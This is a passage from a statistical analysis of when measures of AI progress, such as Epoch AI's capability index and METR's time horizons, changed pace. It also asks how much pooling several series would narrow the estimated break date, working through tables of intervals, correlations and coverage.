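Adding more series does not necessarily make it possible to tell whether they share a break date. In the earlier example of four series, each separate estimate had a standard error of 5 months, and the true dates had a standard deviation of 6 months. A chi-square test that all four dates are equal would reject equality in 36% of samples, even though the pooled 95% interval contains a given series' date only 60% of the time.

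A confidence interval for the gap between the two break dates is more informative than a test result. If the two estimates in the monthly example are two months apart, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −9 to 13 months. This interval includes zero, but also gaps large enough to make pooling harmful. Kim and colleagues' tests can produce such an interval because they work for any fixed gap, not just zero.

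### What happens if we test first and then pool?

A researcher might pool the series if the test does not reject a shared date and report separate dates if it does. The final interval then does not account for using the same data to choose the method. The table shows the resulting coverage for the two series with 4-month errors. Coverage is the chance that a nominal 95% interval contains the true date of a given series. Separate intervals would have 95% coverage in every row.

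| True gap, months | Test rejects a shared date | Typical error of the pooled date, months | Coverage if we always pool | Coverage if we test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.8 | 95% | 94% |
| 3 | 8% | 3.2 | 92% | 91% |
| 6 | 19% | 4.1 | 81% | 83% |
| 12 | 56% | 6.6 | 44% | 73% |
| 16 | 81% | 8.5 | 19% | 82% |

Testing first helps when the gap between the break dates is large, because the test then often prevents pooling. However, passing the test does not improve the pooled interval's coverage in this example, because the error of the pooled date is statistically independent of the estimated gap. With a true gap of 12 months, coverage is 44% whether or not the series pass.

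The samples that fail the test have a different bias. A researcher reports separate dates only when the estimates are at least 11.1 months apart, so if the true gap is six months, any reported gap will be at least 1.85 times the true one.

With a less strict significance level, the test misses fewer gaps. At the 20% level, the chance of detecting a six-month gap rises from 19% to 42%, but the test also rejects one in five dates that are shared. Partial pooling avoids the choice between pooling the series fully and not pooling them at all.

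## When did AI progress series change pace, taken one at a time?

Epoch AI estimates that its capability index changed pace in April 2024, the only break date for the main AI series that comes with a confidence interval. Researchers have reported several other changes of pace, but they either give a date without an interval or compare growth before and after a date they chose themselves.

### What the series measure

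Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures an input, while benchmark indices and time horizons measure what finished models can do.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. It separates AI models only over a limited range, because very weak models all score close to zero and very strong ones close to 100%. To follow progress for longer, Epoch AI combines around 40 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability passes difficulty. The scale assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (released August 2025).

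METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person takes to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI model, it then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers work with their logarithms. A constant doubling time then appears as a straight line, and a change in the doubling time as a kink.

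Most analyses keep only the models that set a new record on release. This leaves a short, unevenly spaced series that can never fall.

### The kink of April 2024

Epoch AI estimated ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. The two connected lines that best fit these 17 points meet on 8 April 2024. The record score rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast. The bootstrap 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date.

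The interval for the date extends 13 months before the estimate but only four months after it. No model set a record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, and two thirds of the interval falls in that gap.

Epoch AI also compared the two connected lines with a single straight line, using two information criteria for which lower values are better. The Akaike criterion was 43.6 for the two lines and 48.8 for the single line, and the Bayesian criterion was 47.0 and 50.4. In 2,000 bootstrap samples, the two lines scored better 90% of the time on the Akaike criterion and about 80% of the time on the Bayesian. This is moderate evidence for a kink over a constant pace, but Epoch AI did not compare the kink with smooth exponential growth.

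The old slope depends heavily on early data. Four of the six records set before the break fall in the 14 weeks between 8 December 2021 and 15 March 2022. Their scores have confidence intervals 18 to 33 points wide, compared with 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro, the last record-setter. Epoch AI warns against relying on individual scores from before 2023, though it says its conclusions do not change substantially without them. But if we drop those models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are almost the only evidence about the old slope.

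The date also depends on the requirement that the lines meet. The table shows the results of refitting the same 17 points without that requirement.

| Fit | Break | Slope before, points a year | Slope after, points a year | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | None | 10.9 | 10.9 | 237 |
| Two lines that meet | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138 |
| Two free lines, split at the first reasoning models | September 2024 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 133 |
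| Two free lines, best split | Between March 2023 and February 2024 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 87 |

If the fit allows a jump at the break, the best break falls in the gap after GPT-4, and the slope hardly changes. The second line starts about 14 points below the first, equivalent to a pause of almost a year in otherwise steady progress. The Akaike criterion for this fit is 37.8, better than the 43.6 for the kink. The steep early slope comes from the same imprecise scores, so the pause is not well established either. But the 17 data points do not clearly favour a kink once we allow other kinds of break.

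Revising one score also moves the date slightly. In the original data, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in May 2024 and held the record until September. Epoch AI's newer data list a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. If we lower the May score accordingly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets a record in June, and the kink moves five weeks later, to 13 May 2024.

### Time horizons

Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. This is six months after the estimated date for the ECI and outside that estimate's 90% interval, but Epoch AI published no interval for the October date, so we cannot tell whether the two dates differ.

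METR compares growth over periods with different starting years. In January 2026, it published new estimates after enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The table gives the doubling times, with confidence intervals where METR reported them.

| Period | Old tasks, days | New tasks, days |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
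| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time is shorter for later starting years, so growth has sped up. These figures do not show when, because a single kink and a gradual acceleration would both produce this pattern. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report noted a possible speed-up in 2024, but based on only six data points.

The choice of tasks affects the apparent acceleration. With the new tasks, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes make the trend steeper by lowering early values and raising later ones, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

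The estimates have changed little since then. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and Poleg, who charts METR's results file, gives later doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. More seriously, the tasks are now too short for the best models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so another change of pace would be hard to detect.

### Was there a break at all?

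In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The curves were:

- a single straight line
- a line with a break at an estimated date, if the data favoured one
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
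- five curves that accelerate smoothly, including a quadratic and an exponential.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the following six months. It then repeated the test, adding one observation each time, until it reached the end of the record.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across these three measures, but several other accelerating curves also did well on each one. A smooth curve has no break date, so the comparison is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up suddenly.

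WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for its restricted conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

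### Separate lines for reasoning models

Epoch AI later updated the comparison for the ECI with data from 1 September 2026. Record-setting reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, and non-reasoning models by 6. The reasoning trend line covers 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning line covers ten, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

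Epoch AI sorted the models by type, so the data did not determine the split. Developers released models of both types for several months, so one line does not replace the other on a single date. The sorting is also approximate, because Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Its April report notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at around the same time.

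The connected fit might date the change too early. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. Forcing the lines to meet pulls the estimated break towards this crossing point, so the April 2024 kink could reflect a change that happened in September.

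### Training compute

Growth in training compute has no published break date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. This estimate assumes a constant growth rate over the whole period and comes without a test for a break, so it is not evidence that the rate stayed the same.

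Growth in a related series, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, slowed instead, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI links the faster growth in 2023 to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's H100 chip. The comparison divides the data by calendar year, so it doesn't estimate when the change happened. It also includes chips that run finished models, not only those that train new ones.

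### A possible second change in late 2025

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, the AI company Anthropic looked for a more recent break. It built its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fitted two lines to the scores of its own record-setting models, trying the break at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview.

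Depending on which of three breaks is chosen, the new slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one. The lowest ratio comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.5, for which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives slopes of 15.5 points a year before and 28.8 after. Mythos Preview is the only model after the latest break, so the new slope there depends entirely on its score, which is imprecise because few benchmarks are hard enough for the model. Anthropic also says that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the score, and that it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

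More models were available to compare by November 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

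The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

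As with the 2024 break, a jump could account for part of the change. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit the data quite well.

The apparent second break may also be the first break happening later at another company. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. On this view, each company's pace roughly doubled once, rather than the whole industry's pace doubling twice.

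The public ECI scores are broadly consistent with a later change at Anthropic, but the result depends heavily on a single model. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If we stop at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the second rate is 16 points a year.

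In simulations by Epoch AI, an index like the ECI reliably detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. But the simulated data had a single, sudden break, and detecting such a break is easier than dating it.

### Which dates are estimates?

Several of these analyses report an interval for a slope or for the ratio of two slopes. These intervals are calculated with the dividing date fixed, so they do not show how uncertain that date is. For example, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes how much faster the AECI has grown since October 2025, but the change could have come some months earlier or later.

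| Series | Date of the change | How the date was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, all record-setting models | 8 April 2024 (90% interval: 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024) | Estimated, with an interval |
| Time horizon, connected lines | October 2024 | Estimated, without an interval |
| Time horizon, doubling times | 2023 or 2024 | Starting years chosen by METR |
| ECI, reasoning and non-reasoning models | From September 2024 | Split by type of model |
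| AECI, Mythos Preview system card | One of the three preceding models | Three breaks chosen by Anthropic |
| AECI, METR's assessment | October 2025 | Comparison of two periods |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2024 | Split by calendar year |
| WeirdML V2 index | None | A single line fitted best |
| Training compute | None | One constant rate assumed |

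## How much would pooling AI series narrow the date?

Pooling the main measures of AI progress would probably shorten the interval for the 2024 break by a few months at most. No one appears to have published a joint estimate. Epoch AI fitted its four measures separately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, reports only that its April 2024 break is consistent with METR's time horizons. A rough calculation from Epoch AI's published data can illustrate the possible gain, but it can't replace a joint estimate.

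### How noisy is the ECI?

Epoch AI does not report σ for its two connected lines, but the Akaike criterion of 43.6 implies it. For a least-squares fit with k parameters to n points, the criterion is

n log(sum of squared residuals / n) + 2k.

With 17 data points and four parameters, the sum of squared residuals is 138. Dividing by 13 (17 − 4) gives a noise variance of 10.6, so σ is about 3.3 points.

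The slope rises by 7.1 points a year, and the break comes 59% of the way through the record. The kink formula then gives a standard deviation of

2 × 3.26 / (7.12 × √(17 × 0.59 × 0.41)) = 0.45 years, or 5.4 months.

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side, so it is 17.8 months long. It runs from July 2023 to January 2025. Epoch AI's bootstrap interval is about as long but lies about four months earlier.

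### Adding equally good series

Suppose other series broke in the same month as the ECI and date the break equally well. The table gives the length in months of the pooled 90% interval for different values of ρ, the correlation between the series' errors.

| Number of series | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 16.9 |
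| 3 | 10.3 | 13.0 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 |

Pooling three independent series would narrow the interval by more than seven months, but pooling three series correlated at ρ = 0.8 would narrow it by little more than one month. Narrowing the interval to three months would take about 35 independent series, far more than there are long-running measures of AI progress.

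### Adding the time horizons

The most obvious second series is METR's time horizon, which Epoch AI's page lists for 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Fitting two connected lines to the logarithms of these horizons reproduces Epoch AI's result. Growth rises by about 40%, from 1.8 to 2.6 doublings a year, and the lines meet on 7 October 2024. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 doublings, so a typical record lies about 25% above or below the trend.

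The kink formula assumes evenly spaced observations, but two of these records date from 2019 and 2020 and the other 13 from March 2023 or later. Calculating the error in each line's height at the break from the actual release dates instead gives a standard deviation for the break date of 4.4 months for the time horizons and 5.9 months for the ECI. The time horizons' break date is more precise partly because the two early models help determine the slope before the break.

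With these values, the 90% interval is 14.5 months long for the time horizons alone and 19.3 months for the ECI alone. The next table shows the pooled interval if both series broke on the same date and the researcher gave them the best possible weights.

| Correlation between the errors | Pooled 90% interval, months | Reduction from the time horizons alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 13.1 | 10% |
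| 0.5 | 13.9 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 14.4 | less than 1% |

Relative to the uncertainty in each series, the ECI's kink is about 75% as large as the time horizon's. If the two series had a correlation of 0.75, adding the ECI to the time horizons would not narrow the date, because a companion series adds nothing when the ratio of its break to the main series' break equals the correlation between them.

### A joint fit to the actual data

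A researcher can also fit connected lines to both series with one shared break date, giving the noisier series less weight. The approximate 90% interval contains every date whose weighted misfit is within 2.71 of the minimum. The results in the table assume that the errors in one series are independent of those in the other.

| Data | Best date | 90% interval | Length, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 8 April 2024 | October 2023 to October 2024 | 12.5 |
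| Time horizons | 7 October 2024 | March 2024 to April 2025 | 12.8 |
| Both | Mid-July 2024 | January to December 2024 | 10.8 |

Pooling shortens the ECI's interval by 14%, compared with the 29% expected from two equally good, independent series. The pooled interval also starts about three months later than the ECI's own and ends almost two months later. The gain is small because early break dates fit the time horizons only slightly worse than later ones, so the time horizons do little to rule out the first months of 2024.

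All three intervals are shorter than the formula's because the misfit grows faster with distance from the best date than the formula assumes. With so few observations, different methods can give quite different lengths, so it is best to compare intervals calculated the same way. Epoch AI's bootstrap gives a longer interval for the ECI than this method does, and a bootstrap of the joint fit might also give a longer one.

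### How correlated are the errors?

Published correlations between AI measures are high, but they are mostly between the scores themselves, not between deviations from trend. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with known horizons. They predicted the horizons of the remaining models with an R² of 0.85, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.92. Both measures rise over time, so the correlation would be high even if their deviations from trend were unrelated.

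Using 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) similarly finds that the best scores on different benchmarks rose together. This suggests that the benchmarks measure a common ability, but it does not give us ρ.

Epoch AI's tables allow a more direct check because 26 models have both an ECI score and a time horizon. These models' deviations from the fitted trends in the two measures have a correlation of 0.68. This figure includes models such as Qwen2-72B, which were far behind the best models on both measures when they came out. Among the 13 models that set a record on at least one measure, the correlation is only 0.30, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

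The smaller group is more relevant to the break date, because only record-setters enter the two fits. But 13 models are too few to distinguish weak correlation from strong. If ρ is between 0.3 and 0.7, three series as good as the ECI would give a 90% interval of 13 to 16 months, rather than the 10 months expected from independent series.

Some correlation is likely, because an unusually good model tends to score well on both measures and a quiet period without major releases affects both trends. But only four models (GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5) set records on both measures. If the errors come mainly from individual models, the two break dates share less error than ρ implies.

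Specialisation also weakens the correlation. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which two components account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is general capability, and the second is a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models, which are strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was 4.7 points below the ECI trend, but its time horizon was 30% above trend.

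Indices that emphasise the same skills are likely to have more strongly correlated errors. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that time horizons correlate fairly well with Anthropic's own version of the ECI and suggests that both may depend heavily on coding tasks. Epoch AI's mathematics index is even less independent of the ECI, because both include results from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and so share some errors.

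### What could training compute add?

Training compute has no known break in 2024, so it should not enter the pool as another series with a kink. Ho and colleagues' results also suggest that a change in compute growth cannot easily explain the ECI's kink. They model capability as

C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Llama models, they estimate that k averages 0.168. Their own version of the April 2024 break raises capability growth from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. If compute alone had caused this increase of 0.337, the logarithm of compute would have had to grow faster by 0.337/0.168 = 2.0 a year. Annual growth in compute would then have risen from the roughly fivefold rate that Epoch AI estimates to 37-fold.

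The three families give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, so the new growth rate could be from 27-fold to 83-fold. Even the smallest of these increases would have been obvious. A smaller compute kink is possible but would explain only part of the change in capability.

A series without a break can still help if its errors are correlated with the ECI's. If the correlation ρ is known, such a series would shorten the ECI's 17.8-month interval to 17.0 months at ρ = 0.3, 15.4 at ρ = 0.5 and 10.7 at ρ = 0.8. A strong correlation is plausible because, on Ho and colleagues' estimate of k, doubling a model's training compute adds about 2.8 ECI points, nearly as much as the noise of 3.3 points.

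The available compute data are not good enough to use this. Epoch AI's table gives a numerical estimate of training compute for only seven of the 15 models that set a time-horizon record. For several other models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, the notes give estimates inferred from benchmark scores. Those estimates cannot be used to correct the ECI, because an unusually high score would also raise the compute estimate.

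A break in compute may also come months before the matching break in the ECI, because developers train a model before they release it. A researcher who knew the delay could shift one series to line up the breaks, but estimating an unknown delay uses up much of the information that pooling would add.

### Did the ECI and the time horizons break together?

The estimated break dates are April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for the time horizons, but this six-month gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of 7.3 months, and its 95% interval runs from the time horizons breaking eight months before the ECI to 20 months after it.

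The joint fit also does not reject a shared date. Requiring one raises the weighted misfit by 1.7 compared with separate dates, below the 5% critical value of 3.84. This is weak evidence that the dates are the same, because the test comparing the two dates would detect a true six-month gap only about 13% of the time. The gap would have to be about 21 months for an 80% chance of detection.

The next table again uses series as good as the ECI with independent errors, and assumes that their true break dates are six months apart, half in April and half in October. The last column gives the chance that the pooled 90% interval contains the break date of any one series.

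| Number of series | Pooled 90% interval, months | Chance of containing a given series' date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.6 | 80% |
| 4 | 8.9 | 70% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 46% |

With ten series, the interval would typically run from mid-April to early October, centred on early July, and would narrowly exclude both true dates. For the actual pair, the time horizons get more weight, which moves the pooled date towards October. The nominal 90% interval would then contain the time horizons' date in 84% of samples and the ECI's in 71%.

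Similar measures need not break together, even when they come from the same experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design and interpret machine-learning experiments. It compared each model with human experts on the computing power needed to reach a given result and on the quality of the final result. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months afterwards, while the quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Only efficiency seems to have a break, and its date has no interval because Jaffe and Sherburn fitted separate trends before and after the release of GPT-5.2.

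Pooling the ECI and the time horizons also assumes that both have a real kink. Ho and colleagues' detection method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The method counts a change as an acceleration if the slope at least doubles, and the April 2024 change fell just short, with the slope rising to 1.95 times its earlier value. A second series adds evidence for a kink, but less if the two series share some errors.

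### Could a change in measurement look like a common break?

Both measures combine easier and harder tests to cover a wide range of ability. If the harder tests separate models more sharply than the method allows for, steady progress will seem to speed up once the best models reach them. If this happened to both measures in 2024, they would appear to share a break even though the pace of progress had not changed.

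*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes part of this problem, which is that long-run comparisons are harder because the set of informative benchmarks changes over time. Pooling cannot correct an error that affects every series at the same time. It would only date the change in measurement more precisely.

Measures based on different tests offer a better check. Epoch AI's WeirdML index showed no acceleration, but it has too little early data to confirm or rule out a measurement problem.

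### A second break in newer data

The two series in these calculations end in November 2025, shortly after the possible second acceleration at Anthropic began. Extending them into 2026 would add observations but might require a model with two breaks, because a search for one break can return a date between two real ones.

The second change may also have been gradual. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the causes built up over several months, there is no single date to estimate. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more continuous than the single break in its simulations.

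A second break is less evident when all developers are combined, because Epoch AI describes all record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 with one straight line. A researcher could therefore reasonably use one break for the whole industry but two for Anthropic's models.

### Few records, unevenly spaced

The kink formula assumes that the noise is equally large throughout the record, which is clearly false for the ECI. The six records before the break account for 81% of the sum of squared residuals, mostly because of Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Allowing the noise to differ before and after the break raises the standard deviation of the ECI's break date from 5.9 to 8.3 months and lengthens its 90% interval from 19 to 27 months. The interval for the time horizons lengthens only from 14.5 to 15.0 months. If the errors in the two series are independent, pooling them then gives an interval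 of 13.1 months, so nearly all the precision comes from the time horizons.

Using only record-setters also makes the errors depend on one another. An unusually high score keeps later models out of the series until one beats it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's score kept out Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So records can come later or further apart for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress, and the formula does not account for this.

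Carrying the latest record forward to every day adds no information. It would turn the 17 ECI records into more than 1,400 daily values, nearly all copies of the day before. Treating those values as independent, with the same σ, would shrink the 90% interval from 18 months to less than two without justification. Epoch AI tried carrying records forward as one of four ways of preparing the data, along with interpolating between records and using only the main releases of three developers, and its broad conclusions about acceleration did not change.
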